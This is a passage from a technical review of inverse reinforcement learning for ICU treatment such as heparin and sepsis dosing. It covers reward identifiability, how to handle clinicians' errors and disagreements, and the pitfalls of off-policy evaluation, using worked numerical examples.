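The table also shows how a second hospital could settle the matter, since only B fits if its clinicians raise the rate for 84% of patients. Cao and colleagues prove that records from two settings can determine the reward up to a constant if the clinicians share a reward and the settings differ enough, either in how patients respond or in how heavily clinicians discount the future. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also treats the case of three settings. Full identification may not be necessary, because *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that sufficiently independent dynamics can guarantee transfer without it.

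Comparing the two sets of records partly tests whether the clinicians share a reward. If no single reward fits both sets, either the clinicians have different goals or the model of how they choose is wrong. Finding a reward that fits both is weaker evidence that they share one, since a single reward might fit both sets even if their goals differ.

The hospitals also have to differ more than the early theory suggests. In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) construct two settings that meet the formal condition for identification but in which actions hardly affect what happens next. A reward with the wrong sign, which penalises what the experts want, fits their behaviour in both settings almost perfectly but fails badly in a third setting where actions matter. An analyst who knew the experts'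 policies exactly could detect the small misfit, but with a finite number of records it would look like noise.

They replace the yes-or-no condition with an angle θ that measures how differently the two settings respond to actions. Their upper bound on the loss in a new setting is proportional to 1/sin²(θ/2), so halving a small angle roughly quadruples the bound. In a simulated grid world where wind pushed the two experts in different directions, the learned rewards transferred better when the wind was stronger and when there were more demonstrations. The experiments used between 1,000 and 1,000,000 demonstrations from each expert, while Lim and Lee had 1,911 heparin admissions in all for a much more complicated problem.

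This is discouraging for dosing, because patients at two general hospitals probably respond to heparin in broadly similar ways. But Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that a reward learned in a single setting transfers approximately to settings close enough to it. A hospital with nearly the same patients could therefore use the reward with limited risk. This guarantee doesn't cover a hospital with very different patients, which has more to gain from a transferable reward.

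Researchers could look for larger differences by comparing groups of patients, such as those with and without heparin resistance. The method in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* collects demonstrations from each setting, then returns to the settings that would most reduce the remaining uncertainty about the reward. But clinicians may also have different goals for the groups that respond most differently. A clinician may accept less bleeding risk in a frail patient, and an algorithm that assumes one shared reward would have to model that caution as something other than a difference in goals.

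Comparing individual clinicians who treat similar patients avoids some of this ambiguity. If one plans for the next six hours and another for the next week, the difference in their doses helps separate immediate rewards from future ones. However, the analyst would have to know how far ahead each clinician plans, and MIMIC doesn't reliably show who chose a dose.

Differences in charting habits distort all these comparisons. If one hospital records bleeding around catheters and another doesn't, clinicians who follow the same dosing rule at both will appear to have different goals.

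## What happens when clinicians err or disagree

Many recorded heparin doses missed their target. *Machine Learning and Decision Support in Critical Care* cites a study in which up to two-thirds of first doses missed the target. According to *A Clinical Prediction Model to Predict Heparin Treatment Outcomes*, 35.1% of 3,607 MIMIC-III patients had an aPTT in the therapeutic range after heparin, while 47.6% were below it and 17.3% above. Among 1,549 patients from Peking Union Medical College Hospital, 48.7% were in range, 28.1% below and 23.3% above.

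A clinician could choose a sensible dose and still miss the target. Ghassemi and colleagues, who studied those first doses, found missed targets whatever the dose was, and attributed them to the many personal factors that affect a patient's response to heparin. Predicting that response from age, gender, race, type of intensive-care unit and SOFA score raised their measure of accuracy by only 0.06 compared with using weight alone.

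More suspiciously, aPTT results below the range outnumbered those above it by nearly three to one in the Boston data, while the counts were much closer in the Beijing data. The Boston clinicians may have been guarding against bleeding, or they may have kept underestimating how much heparin their patients needed. A learned reward should reflect the caution but not the underestimate, and we can't tell from the aPTT results alone which it was.

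### Why a dose may not reveal a goal

A nurse might misread an aPTT of 74 seconds as 47 and raise the infusion rate. The Boltzmann-rational model allows for random slips like this, but in the model they become exponentially rarer as they become more harmful, and slips with an infusion pump needn't follow that pattern. If staff accidentally enter a dangerous rate instead of the right one in 1 of every 1,000 decisions, and α = 2, the inferred reward for the dangerous rate is only ln(999)/2, or about 3.5 points, lower than for the right one, however lethal the dangerous rate is.

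Systematic errors are harder to deal with because they don't average out. *Clinical decision making under uncertainty* notes that most guidelines base the heparin dose on weight, which can give obese patients an improper dose. A hospital that follows such a rule makes the same error with every obese patient. A larger database then only strengthens an algorithm's inference that clinicians wanted the results the rule produced.

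Clinicians can also differ without making a mistake. The same paper reports significant variation between guidelines in the loading dose, the infusion rate and how often to test the aPTT, so clinicians who follow different guidelines will treat similar patients differently.

Finally, clinicians can only choose from what the hospital has. If the pharmacy runs short of norepinephrine, they may use less of it or switch to another drug. The Boltzmann formula compares the chosen dose with every dose available, so an algorithm that wrongly counts the missing doses as available will infer that clinicians disliked them. An analyst could remove those doses from the comparison, but only if the records showed the shortage.

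### The same 70% from two causes

Suppose that clinicians start 70% of similar patients on a low dose of heparin and 30% on a high dose. With α = 1, the Boltzmann-rational model infers that they value the low dose more by

ln(70 / 30) ≈ 0.85

To see what might lie behind that number, suppose the low dose brings 30% of patients into range and causes bleeding in 1%, while the high dose brings 80% into range and causes bleeding in 5%. A result in range earns +1, and a bleed costs some number of points. Two quite different groups of clinicians would produce the same records:

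| Clinicians | Points lost for a bleed | Bleeding they expect at the high dose | Value of low dose | Value of high dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averse to bleeding | 33.7 | 5% | −0.04 | −0.89 |
| Mistaken about the drug | 10 | 14.5% | 0.20 | −0.65 |

The gap is 0.85 in both rows. The clinicians in the first row know the drug's effects and accept fewer results in range to avoid a few bleeds. Those in the second row care much less about bleeding but think the high dose causes nearly three times as much bleeding as it actually does. If someone corrected them, they would value the high dose at 0.30 and the low dose at 0.20. Under the same model, they would then start 52% of patients on the high dose instead of 30%.

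An algorithm that uses an accurate dynamics model and doesn't account for false beliefs will infer the penalty of 33.7 in both cases. It will then recommend the low dose to clinicians who would slightly prefer the high one if they knew the facts, and it will apply the exaggerated penalty to any other drug that shares the reward. More records of the same kind won't distinguish the two explanations, because they don't include how much bleeding the clinicians expect. Asking the clinicians for that estimate would.

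### Two camps that average to indifference

Suppose that half the clinicians always start with the low dose because they worry about bleeding, and the other half always start with the high dose because they worry about clots. The pooled records show an even split, so the inferred difference in value is ln(50/50) = 0, which implies indifference even though every clinician has a preference. The learned reward would therefore favor neither dose, and a small error in the dynamics model could determine which one the trained policy chooses.

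A middle dose is the obvious compromise, and both camps may consider it second best. But neither ever gives it, so the reward inferred from their pooled records is far lower for the middle dose than for the other two.

Copying the pooled records causes a related problem. Every clinician in this hospital doses consistently, but a policy that chose between the two doses at random every hour would give only 3% of patients the same dose for six hours in a row.

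An algorithm can try to find the camps itself. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*, a dissertation by Islam (2026), describes a method that sorts patients' stays into groups, fits a separate reward and policy to each group, and repeats the sorting until it settles. Islam tested it on three sets of hospital records using F1, a score from 0 to 1 for how well predicted treatments match recorded ones. Allowing several groups raised F1 from 0.622 to 0.763 on MIMIC-III. It made little difference at the Mayo Clinic (0.597 to 0.609) and slightly lowered F1 at Christiana Care, a health system in Delaware (0.623 to 0.601).

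This approach has the advantage of working without records of which clinician treated which patient. But stays also differ in how sick the patients were, so a group of stays may represent a kind of patient rather than a school of thought among clinicians, and the F1 score would rise in either case.

### Why simpler explanations don't settle it

Both examples assume the Boltzmann-rational model. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) considered what can be inferred from behaviour without assuming a model of error, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide a person's decision-making into a reward and a planner, which is a rule for turning a reward into choices. A careful clinician and a careless one may have the same reward but different planners. Records of behaviour show only the choices that a reward and planner produce together.

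Take a hospital where clinicians always give the low dose. Each of these explanations fits the records perfectly:

- They value giving the low dose, and they choose well.
- They value avoiding the low dose, and they always choose the worst option.
- They value nothing in particular, and they give the low dose out of habit.

Most people would reject all three explanations for a more realistic one, such as that the clinician was concerned about bleeding and misjudged the risk to some extent. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that a preference for simpler explanations does not lead an algorithm to the realistic one.

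They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes its reward and planner. A few extra lines turn the shortest program that reproduces the clinicians' doses into any of the three explanations above, so each of them is almost as short as that program. The realistic account also has to reproduce the doses, so it can't be much shorter. It is probably longer, because it contains facts about beliefs and values that aren't needed to reproduce the doses. A preference for short programs therefore gives no reason to choose the realistic account, and may count against it.

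Preferring simpler explanations of the doses isn't enough to determine even whether the reward is positive or negative. If we reverse the reward in a sensible explanation and have the planner choose the worst option instead of the best, the doses stay the same and the program grows by only a few lines.

"A few lines" is a constant that depends on the programming language. Choosing a language in which competent planning takes especially little code would assume that clinicians plan competently, which is the point in dispute.

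This problem is deeper than the ambiguity that remains with good clinicians, because assuming a particular planner would still leave several possible rewards. The result applies when behaviour is the only evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that separating goals from errors requires normative assumptions about what counts as a preference and what counts as a mistake, which observation can't supply.

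Dosing researchers could add such assumptions in several ways. They could assume a fixed planner, as the Boltzmann-rational model does, and attribute any remaining pattern to the reward. They could set part of the reward in advance and infer the error. In the 70% example, a bleeding penalty of 10 would imply that clinicians expected bleeding in 14.5% of patients at the high dose. Or they could treat other evidence as a sign of a mistake, such as a clinician's statement of regret or a rate change that staff reverse within minutes, before any new test result. An analyst could look for such reversals in MIMIC's infusion times.

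### Dropping treatment that departs from the consensus

Bovenzi and colleagues assume that clinicians mostly agree on good treatment and that a large departure from the common pattern is a sign of error. They fit a maximum-entropy reward to all the records, use it to score each patient's treatment, discard the worst-scoring half, and fit a new reward to the rest. They applied this to 4,488 patients with low blood pressure and 6,224 with sepsis. The actions were types of treatment, such as vasopressors or antibiotics, and did not include dose levels.

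The score for a patient's treatment is

C = exp(average of [r_given − r_best])

For each decision, r_given is the expected reward of the patient's next condition after the treatment the clinician gave, and r_best is the same quantity for the treatment that ranks highest under the first reward. If the losses on three decisions are 0, 0 and 0.4 points, the average loss is 0.13 and C is 0.88.

Averaging can hide a serious mistake. In a stay of 50 decisions, losing a full point on one decision gives a score of 0.98, whereas losing 0.05 on every decision gives 0.95, so the method would discard the patient with the small losses first. The score also measures only effects one step ahead, so it undervalues treatments whose benefits come later.

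The larger problem is that the method judges quality by consensus. If 70% of clinicians share a false belief about a drug, the method will tend to discard the records of the 30% who were right. It will also tend to discard a case in which a clinician stopped heparin because of bleeding that nobody charted. When clinicians are evenly split, small differences in the first reward may determine which side's patients stay in the data.

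Bovenzi and colleagues checked whether the discarded patients were more likely to have died in hospital and found no significant link for low blood pressure (p = 0.29) or sepsis (p = 0.51). They argue, fairly, that death is only one outcome and that patients start out in different conditions. A non-significant result also can't prove that there was no link. But if half the patients received markedly worse treatment, one would hope to see some trace of it in more than 10,000 stays.

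They also report that patients with low scores tended to end in conditions with lower rewards. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the scores and the final rewards come from the same kind of inferred reward. A comparison with random discarding gives better evidence. In the low-blood-pressure group, discarding a random half hardly changed average lactate in the conditions with the lowest rewards (4.32 to 4.35 mmol/L), while discarding the worst-scoring half raised it from 4.53 to 5.30. The scores therefore identify patients who affect the reward, though this doesn't show that their clinicians were wrong.

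In sepsis, the second reward looks no more medically sensible than the first, which favoured conditions where patients were breathing 97% oxygen on average. After the discarding, the figure was 100% in each of the 25 conditions with the highest rewards. Bovenzi and colleagues describe the best conditions after discarding as closer to clinical norms, which is true of heart rate but not of oxygen.

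The paper is also inconsistent about race. In the introduction, Bovenzi and colleagues report that Black patients with sepsis gained significantly more than White patients from a policy without the discarded decisions, and that patients with low blood pressure gained uniformly. In the results and discussion, they report the racial difference among patients with low blood pressure (p = 0.026) and no significant demographic differences of this kind in sepsis. The later sections include detailed test results, so the introduction probably swaps the two conditions. The difference is 0.0098 on a reward scale from −1 to 1, and interpreting it as unequal care depends on the consensus reward being right.

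Bovenzi and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a clear consensus and that errors in the first reward affect which patients they discard. They suggest starting the process from several random points and discarding only patients who score badly every time, or discarding fewer patients per round over more rounds. These changes would make the selection more stable but wouldn't help with a mistake that most clinicians share.

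### Estimating each clinician's bias and consistency

An algorithm can estimate how far to trust each clinician instead of discarding records. Medicine used this idea earlier for diagnostic labels. *Machine Learning and Decision Support in Critical Care* describes a method by Dawid and Skene that combines several experts' opinions on whether patients are fit for anaesthesia, giving more weight to experts who agree more closely with the consensus. Later versions also estimate each expert's bias. One version was always as accurate as the best human annotator at measuring an interval on a heart tracing, without prior information about which annotator that was.

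Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, extend the idea to rewards. Their method, IRLEED, gives each demonstrator i a personal bias εᵢ and a precision βᵢ:

πᵢ(a | s) ∝ exp(βᵢ · Q(s, a; r + εᵢ))

All clinicians share the true reward r, but each acts on r + εᵢ, where εᵢ is that clinician's bias. A clinician who overestimates the harm of bleeding has a bias against high doses. A clinician who often misreads test results has a low precision, βᵢ. The algorithm estimates r and every εᵢ and βᵢ together by looking for the values that make the recorded choices most probable. More precise clinicians have more influence on the estimate of r.

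Beliaev and Pedarsani prove that, in a standard setting where each demonstrator contributes the same amount of data, ordinary inverse reinforcement learning produces a policy that earns exactly the demonstrators' average reward. This is a strong argument against pooling clinicians' records, because a hospital would gain little from a system that doses only as well as its average clinician.

Beliaev and Pedarsani's own method can do better, but the likelihood doesn't determine which part of a clinician's behaviour is bias. Moving a preference from the shared reward r into every clinician's bias εᵢ would fit the records equally well. In the extreme, the shared reward could be zero and each clinician could have a separate one. They therefore add a penalty that keeps the biases small, and they acknowledge that they can't guarantee recovery of the true reward.

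Suppose that each of the two camps gives its preferred dose 99% of the time, which implies that it values that dose about 4.6 points above the other. Because of the penalty, the method chooses the smallest biases that fit, which are +4.6 and −4.6 around a shared reward of zero. The method can therefore distinguish the two camps, which pooling could not do, but its shared reward still favors neither dose. If every clinician holds the same false belief, the smallest biases are zero, so the shared reward includes the mistake.

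The main experiment tested the favourable case, in which demonstrators' errors cancel out. In a simulated grid world, Beliaev and Pedarsani gave each of five demonstrators a random bias drawn from a distribution centred on zero. Over 121 combinations of bias and precision, IRLEED's policies received 30.3% more reward on average than those of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. The advantage was greatest when demonstrators were consistent but biased.

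In an offline test on a simulated moon landing with imprecise and biased demonstrators, IRLEED earned 134% of the best demonstrator's return, compared with 81% for a leading method that treats all demonstrations alike. With clean data, the two methods did about equally well. On a simulated hopping robot, IRLEED did better than the standard method with a mixture of good and bad demonstrations, but worse than it did with the good ones alone.

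None of these tests involved patients, and only the grid world included a check of the reward itself. The success with heart tracings is also hard to apply to dosing, because an interval on a tracing has a correct length that someone can measure more carefully. When two clinicians disagree about how much bleeding risk is acceptable, neither is necessarily wrong.

### Rewards that fit clinicians of known quality

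Another group of methods needs only a limit on how far a clinician falls short, and doesn't try to explain why. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024) assume that one expert is optimal and that each other expert i does at most ξᵢ worse, where ξᵢ is known in advance. They look for all the rewards that satisfy both conditions.

An imperfect expert can provide information that a perfect one doesn't. Suppose the best clinician in a hospital always raises the heparin rate in a certain situation. The records then show that raising it is at least as good as leaving it unchanged, but not how much better it is. Suppose also that a colleague always leaves it unchanged, and everyone agrees that this choice is at most 0.2 points worse. Raising the rate must then be between 0 and 0.2 points better, which rules out any reward function that implies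 a larger difference.

The colleague's records help narrow down the reward function only if the colleague sometimes chooses a different dose from the best clinician and does nearly as well. If the assumed limit on how much worse the colleague does is very loose, the records rule out nothing. Poiani and colleagues also show that estimating the full set of compatible reward functions takes more data than it does with a single expert. Their analysis assumes that researchers can pick any situation and observe what every expert would do in it, but a real patient in a given situation gets one dose, usually from one team.

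Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, remove the need for a perfect expert. Their paper, from May 2026, describes each demonstrator by an occupancy d, which is the discounted share of time spent in each combination of condition and action. The expected reward is then r · d. A reward fits if, for every demonstrator k,

(highest possible r · d) − r · dₖ ≤ εₖ

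where εₖ, unlike IRLEED's bias, is the most that demonstrator k could fall short. The method keeps only the rewards that satisfy the condition for everyone, so each new demonstrator can narrow the set but never widen it.

Kim and colleagues prove two guarantees, both assuming that the limits don't exclude the true reward. First, the remaining rewards are close to the right ones if some mixture of the demonstrators comes close to optimal behaviour and their limits are small. Second, the method can work even if no demonstrator is close to optimal, as long as the demonstrators' strengths cover enough different situations and their limits are tight. For example, if one clinician doses heparin well in kidney failure and another does so after surgery, together they could reveal a reward that neither follows consistently.

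In a simulated grid with 20 shortcuts, each demonstrator knew only one shortcut and ignored the rest. The best route under the reward that the method selected fell short by 0.389 with one demonstrator and by only 0.043 with 20. A maximum-entropy method that pooled the data barely improved, with its shortfall going from 0.564 to 0.550. In a second test, researchers trained a small language model on answers from five demonstrators, each of whom knew how to use one of five arithmetic tools. With all five demonstrators, the model ranked the correct answer above a nearly correct one 75% of the time, while the pooled method averaged 32% across the tests.

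These are large improvements over pooling, but every demonstrator in the grid comparison had the same precision and no personal bias. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the method would beat IRLEED.

The result also depends heavily on the analyst's limits on how wrong each camp could be. In the hospital with two camps, let d be the advantage of the low dose over the high one. If neither camp can be more than 0.5 points from the best choice, d must lie between −0.5 and 0.5. The method treats disagreement between competent clinicians as evidence that the choice matters little, which is often reasonable. But if an analyst decides that the high-dose camp could be wrong by as much as 5 points, the same records give a range of −0.5 to 5, most of which favours the low dose.

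Kim and colleagues suggest treating unknown limits as adjustable settings, starting with loose limits and tightening them while checking performance on separate data. In their simulations, they could measure performance against the right answer, but a hospital would need some other measure of good treatment, which is close to what it wanted the algorithm to find. Even with correct limits, a constant reward always fits. To avoid choosing it, they pick the reward that most favours the demonstrators over a policy that everyone accepts is much worse, such as random choice.

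### Weighting the decisions that matter in septic shock

The methods so far evaluate a clinician or a whole stay. But a stay may look good overall even if the clinician made one serious mistake alongside 30 correct routine decisions. Islam's dissertation also proposes CCHAL, a method that weights individual decisions. It is designed to prevent septic shock, a severe form of sepsis with dangerously low blood pressure.

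A shock-prediction model first gives each stay a quality score between 0 and 1. CCHAL spreads this score over the stay's decisions so that similar treatments of patients in similar conditions get similar credit. Then, to measure how much each decision matters, it finds the 15 most similar moments among patients who avoided shock and the 15 most similar among patients who didn't, and compares the treatments they received. The two groups had the same initial level of risk.

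Suppose 12 of the 15 patients who avoided shock received a certain treatment, and 3 of the 15 who went into shock did. After a small correction for the low numbers, the difference between the groups is 0.21, on a scale where 0 means identical treatment and 1 means no overlap. CCHAL rescales this difference and multiplies it by the credit to get the decision's weight. It learns its policy only from stays without shock, and separately fits a reward that ranks those stays above the ones with shock.

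Islam compared CCHAL with seven other methods. The strongest of the seven was generally THEMES, an earlier method that lets the reward change during a stay but doesn't weight individual decisions.

| Method | Mayo Clinic | Christiana Care | MIMIC-III |
|---|---|---|---|
| THEMES | 0.838 | 0.668 | 0.936 |
| CCHAL | 0.861 | 0.675 | 0.935 |
| CCHAL without spreading credit | 0.702 | 0.629 | 0.867 |
| CCHAL without the measure of importance | 0.691 | 0.629 | 0.869 |
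| CCHAL without the comparison with shock stays | 0.686 | 0.630 | 0.873 |

The figures are F1 scores. CCHAL's lead over THEMES is small and well within the variation between repeated runs. Islam concludes from the last three rows that every part of the method is essential. Those rows are also puzzling, because the versions with only two of the three new parts do clearly worse than THEMES, which has none. If each part helped, two should usually be better than none. Some other difference between CCHAL and THEMES may explain this.

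The scores measure agreement with recorded treatment, so they can't show that patients would do better or reward a policy for avoiding the clinicians' mistakes. In one example, CCHAL recommended treatment 65 minutes after the patient arrived, about seven hours before the clinician acted. Islam presents this as a response to early warning signs. That may be right, but Islam also cites evidence that patients often receive treatment they don't need, and one chart can't show whether this patient needed the earlier treatment.

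The quality scores can count a stay as a failure because the clinician gave a vasopressor promptly. The researchers labelled a stay as septic shock, and therefore a failure, if it had a matching diagnosis code and the patient either had persistent low blood pressure or received any vasopressor. SOFA has a similar defect when used as a reward.

Comparing patients who did and didn't go into shock may also make treatment look like an error, simply because sicker patients receive more of it and are more likely to go into shock. Matching patients on 14 measurements and on initial risk reduces this bias but can't account for differences that weren't measured. A mistake that all clinicians make appears equally in both groups, so the method gives it almost no weight in learning the policy, even if it affects the most important decision of the stay.

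Adding imperfect records doesn't always help. In an earlier chapter, Islam weighted whole stays by quality. Adding the lower-quality stays raised F1 from 0.846 to 0.869 on MIMIC-III, but lowered it from 0.722 to 0.627 at Christiana Care, which had fewer patients. Islam tested a simpler method on 104 students in a live statistics course, with good results, but nobody has yet used the clinical versions to treat patients.

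### What hospitals would need to record

IRLEED needs data on who made each decision, which MIMIC doesn't reliably include, and privacy rules make it harder to release more identifying records. *Machine Learning and Decision Support in Critical Care* describes software that removes doctors' names from medical notes before researchers see them. A hospital could use consistent anonymous codes instead, but a single code would still oversimplify many decisions. A senior doctor may set the plan, a junior doctor may write the order, and a nurse may adjust the rate according to a protocol, so it isn't obvious whose bias the algorithm would be estimating.

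CCHAL needs a ranking of stays by quality. Ranking them by outcome is easy, but outcomes depend on luck and how sick the patient was as well as on good care. Preference learning has the same problem when the people ranking stays know how each one ended. Reviewers could judge treatment without seeing the outcome, but experts sometimes disagree even on simpler questions. The same review reports disagreement rates as high as 20–40% for diagnoses from heart tracings.

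The methods of Poiani and Kim need an upper bound on each clinician's error, which is the hardest input to obtain. A hospital can count how often a clinician's patients bleed or miss the aPTT range. But to convert those counts into a shortfall in reward relative to the best possible treatment, it must first decide how many hours out of range are as bad as one bleed, and that tradeoff is part of the reward it was trying to learn.

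## Whether retrospective data can show which reward is better

Suppose a hospital has two dosing policies, one trained on a written reward and one on a learned reward, and wants to know which is better for patients. Its records show how patients fared under their clinicians, not how they would have fared under either policy. Researchers have to estimate that, and they must first decide what counts as a good outcome.

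### Scores that favour one side

In the earlier choice between two starting doses of heparin, the low dose brings 30% of patients into range and causes bleeding in 1%, while the high dose brings 80% into range and causes bleeding in 5%. Suppose the written reward gives +1 for a result in range and ignores bleeding, while the learned reward gives the same +1 but subtracts 33.7 points for a bleed.

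| Policy trained on | Dose it chooses | Score on written reward | Score on learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reward | High | 0.80 | −0.89 |
| Learned reward | Low | 0.30 | −0.04 |

Each policy scores best on the reward it was trained to maximize, which is expected unless training failed. More data wouldn't change that, so this comparison can't show which reward is right.

Roggeveen and colleagues scored each ventilation policy under weightings that it was not trained on. A hospital could likewise score both policies on both rewards to see whether one scores higher on both, though in the heparin example neither does. Even a policy that did could still be unsuitable for clinical use. One of Roggeveen's models ranked in the top tenth and had only positive scores, yet it was biased against one combination of ventilator settings. The researchers found the bias by inspecting the model's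 action values, and thought it could rule out clinical use.

Action matching has a different bias, because it penalises a policy for correcting clinicians' mistakes. If clinicians choose the wrong dose in 30% of decisions, a policy that copies every dose scores 100%, while one that always chooses the right dose scores 70%. The measure also tends to favour learned rewards over written ones, because the algorithm selected the learned reward for how well it explained clinicians' doses.

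Survival, bleeding and clots are fairer measures because their definitions do not depend on the reward function. But it is hard to estimate how often these outcomes would occur under a policy that nobody has followed.

### How a few patients come to carry the estimate

Weighted importance sampling, which *medR* used to compare its rewards, gives more weight to recorded patients whose treatment resembled the new policy's. If π is the new policy and μ is the clinicians' policy, patient i's weight is the product of one ratio per decision:

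Wᵢ = [π(a₁ | s₁) / μ(a₁ | s₁)] × [π(a₂ | s₂) / μ(a₂ | s₂)] × …

The estimate is the weighted average of the patients' results G, which can be returns or simply 1 for survival and 0 for death:

estimate = (W₁G₁ + W₂G₂ + …) / (W₁ + W₂ + …)

Suppose 1,000 patients each have three dosing decisions. At each decision, clinicians give the high dose 20% of the time, and the new policy would give it 80% of the time. Each high dose in a patient's record multiplies that patient's weight by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each low dose multiplies it by 0.2/0.8 = 0.25.

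| High doses received | Patients | Weight of each patient | Share of the total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 64 | 51% |
| 2 | 96 | 4 | 38% |
| 1 | 384 | 0.25 | 10% |
| 0 | 512 | 0.016 | 1% |

Eight patients carry half of the estimate. If one more of them had died, the estimated death rate would be 6.4 percentage points higher. A common summary of this problem is the effective sample size:

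ESS = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

The effective sample size equals the number of patients when all weights are equal, and falls towards 1 as a single patient comes to dominate. Here it is 29. It shrinks quickly as the number of decisions grows. The AI Clinician's records averaged about 14 steps, and with the same probabilities at each step, a hospital would need about 15 million patients for each effective patient.

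Real policies usually differ less from clinicians at each step, but the weights can still become extreme. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) evaluated a policy for antithrombotic (clot-preventing) drugs using data from 44,894 patients in a stroke registry. The effective sample size was 93.6, or 0.21% of the patients, and the largest weight was 9.8 × 10¹⁴. The paper cites a rule of thumb that the effective sample size should be at least 10% of the total. Researchers can cap the weights to stop one patient from dominating the result, but the result then describes a slightly different policy from the one they meant to evaluate.

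A high effective sample size doesn't prove that an estimate is good. Dutta, Liu and Tang, in *Clarifying Uncertainty Quantification in Off-Policy Evaluation*, argue that researchers read too much into it and should report uncertainty that reflects the actual error of their estimate. Effective sample size is calculated from the weights alone, without patients' outcomes, and is highest for a policy that copies clinicians. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) points out that a policy identical to the fitted model of clinicians would have an effective sample size of 500 out of 500 in its data, and that this doesn't show that the fitted model is correct.

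A policy trained on a learned reward will often stay closer to clinicians' doses, so the estimate of its performance will be more precise than the estimate for a policy trained on a written reward, even if the written reward leads to better treatment.

The clinicians' probabilities, μ, are estimates. If a model estimates the chance of a dose at 10% when the true chance was 20%, the ratio at that decision is twice what it should be, and such errors multiply over a stay. Published confidence intervals may not include this uncertainty. The same sepsis study calculated its intervals by resampling its patients 500 times, without refitting any of its models.

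### Simulating the policy, or combining both methods

Model-based evaluation avoids the weights. Researchers fit a dynamics model to the records, let the new policy treat simulated patients, and average the results. A related method, fitted Q evaluation, estimates the policy's action values directly from recorded transitions. *EHR-MPC* (2026), which plans sepsis treatment with a generative model of patients, reports a simulated evaluation. It adds weighted importance sampling so that readers can compare its results with earlier reinforcement learning work on sepsis. The weighted estimate varies a lot when the new policy differs from clinicians', and the accuracy of the simulated estimate depends on how accurate the model is.

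The model tends to be least accurate where the comparison of rewards depends on it most. If the written reward favours a dose that clinicians hardly ever gave, the model has to extrapolate that dose's effects from patients who received other doses. If the model was also used to train the policy, the policy may have learned to exploit the model's errors, and the evaluation will count those errors as benefits.

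Doubly robust estimates start from a model's prediction and use recorded patients to correct it. With a single decision, the formula is

estimate = average of [V̂(sᵢ) + Wᵢ × (Gᵢ − Q̂(sᵢ, aᵢ))]

V̂ is the model's predicted result under the new policy, and Q̂ is its prediction for the dose the patient actually received. Suppose the new policy always gives a certain dose, and the model predicts that 90% of patients will survive on it. Clinicians gave that dose to 20% of similar patients, and 84% of them survived. Those patients each get a weight of 5 and everyone else gets 0, so the average correction is 0.2 × 5 × (0.84 − 0.90) = −0.06, which lowers the estimate to 84%. For longer stays, the method makes such a correction at every step.

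The estimate is called doubly robust because, with enough data, it is right if either the model or the clinicians' probabilities are right. It still uses the weights, so it can be erratic. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies* notes that when the only reward is +1 or −1 at the end, a doubly robust estimate can fall outside that range, although no policy's true value can.

The methods can also give different estimates. In the stroke study, the doubly robust and fitted Q estimates differed by 0.055 even after the researchers capped the weights at 10, which was more than their limit of 0.02 for acceptable agreement. With a different reward, adjusted to reduce confounding, the gap fell to 0.007. The reward being tested can therefore affect whether an evaluation passes its own checks.

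*Position* (2024), a paper calling for a critical reassessment of the field, reports more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on a public sepsis dataset. The performance of reinforcement learning algorithms varied significantly with the evaluation metric and the problem definition, and random policies sometimes did better. A comparison of two rewards should therefore include a random policy. If the random policy scores highest, the evaluation method is probably at fault, and its ranking of the two rewards deserves little trust.

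Two scores may also agree because they are not independent. Yu and Huang report a doubly robust value and an estimated death rate for each of their sepsis rewards, and both measures rank the rewards in almost the same order. But Yu and Huang derived the death rates from estimated returns, so the agreement adds little evidence that the ranking is right.

### When every method agrees on the wrong answer

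All of these methods assume that the records contain everything that affected both the dose and the outcome. In an invented example, 1,000 patients have identical charts, but 300 of them are sicker in a way that clinicians can see and nobody records. The sicker patients have a 50% chance of dying and the others 10%, whatever vasopressor dose they receive. Clinicians give a high dose to 80% of the sicker patients and 20% of the others.

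| Dose | Patients | Sicker patients | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 380 | 240 | 134 | 35% |
| Low | 620 | 60 | 86 | 14% |
| All | 1,000 | 300 | 220 | 22% |

If a policy gives everyone the low dose, weighted importance sampling counts only the 620 patients who received it and estimates a death rate of 14%. A model fitted to the charts also predicts 14%. The doubly robust method's correction to that prediction is zero, so it gives 14% too. The effective sample size of 620 looks adequate. But the true death rate under the policy would be 22%, the same as under the clinicians. Zhao recommends treating agreement between estimators as a diagnostic, because they can share a false assumption.

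If the two policies recommend different amounts of the drug, this error doesn't cancel out in a comparison, even though the same method evaluates both. In this example, a comparison based on the records is biased towards whichever reward leads to lighter treatment, whether people wrote that reward or an algorithm inferred it.

The error can also run in the opposite direction. If clinicians stop a vasopressor because a dying patient has chosen comfort care, and the records don't show that decision, stopping the drug will appear to cause death. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) warns that policies can copy patterns produced by hidden causes, and that measuring their error against recorded doses doesn't reveal this. It proposes changing a patient's measurements in a controlled way and checking whether the recommended treatment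 changes as clinical guidelines would suggest. This test doesn't require estimating survival and would work equally well for policies trained on either kind of reward, but it can only find departures from principles that clinicians have already stated.

### Doses matched to the wrong moment

In *Off by a beat* (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2026), Shengpu Tang, Jiayu Yao, Jenna Wiens and Sonali Parbhoo describe a more basic mistake. According to Emory University, where Tang works, 80% of the sepsis papers they examined had made it, including their own earlier work.

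The mistake comes from dividing a patient's stay into windows of equal length. Researchers summarise the vital signs in each window and pair the summary with the treatment given in that window. But the summary is complete only at the end of the window, while the clinician may have chosen the treatment near the beginning. The algorithm then treats the summary as the reason for a decision that came before it.

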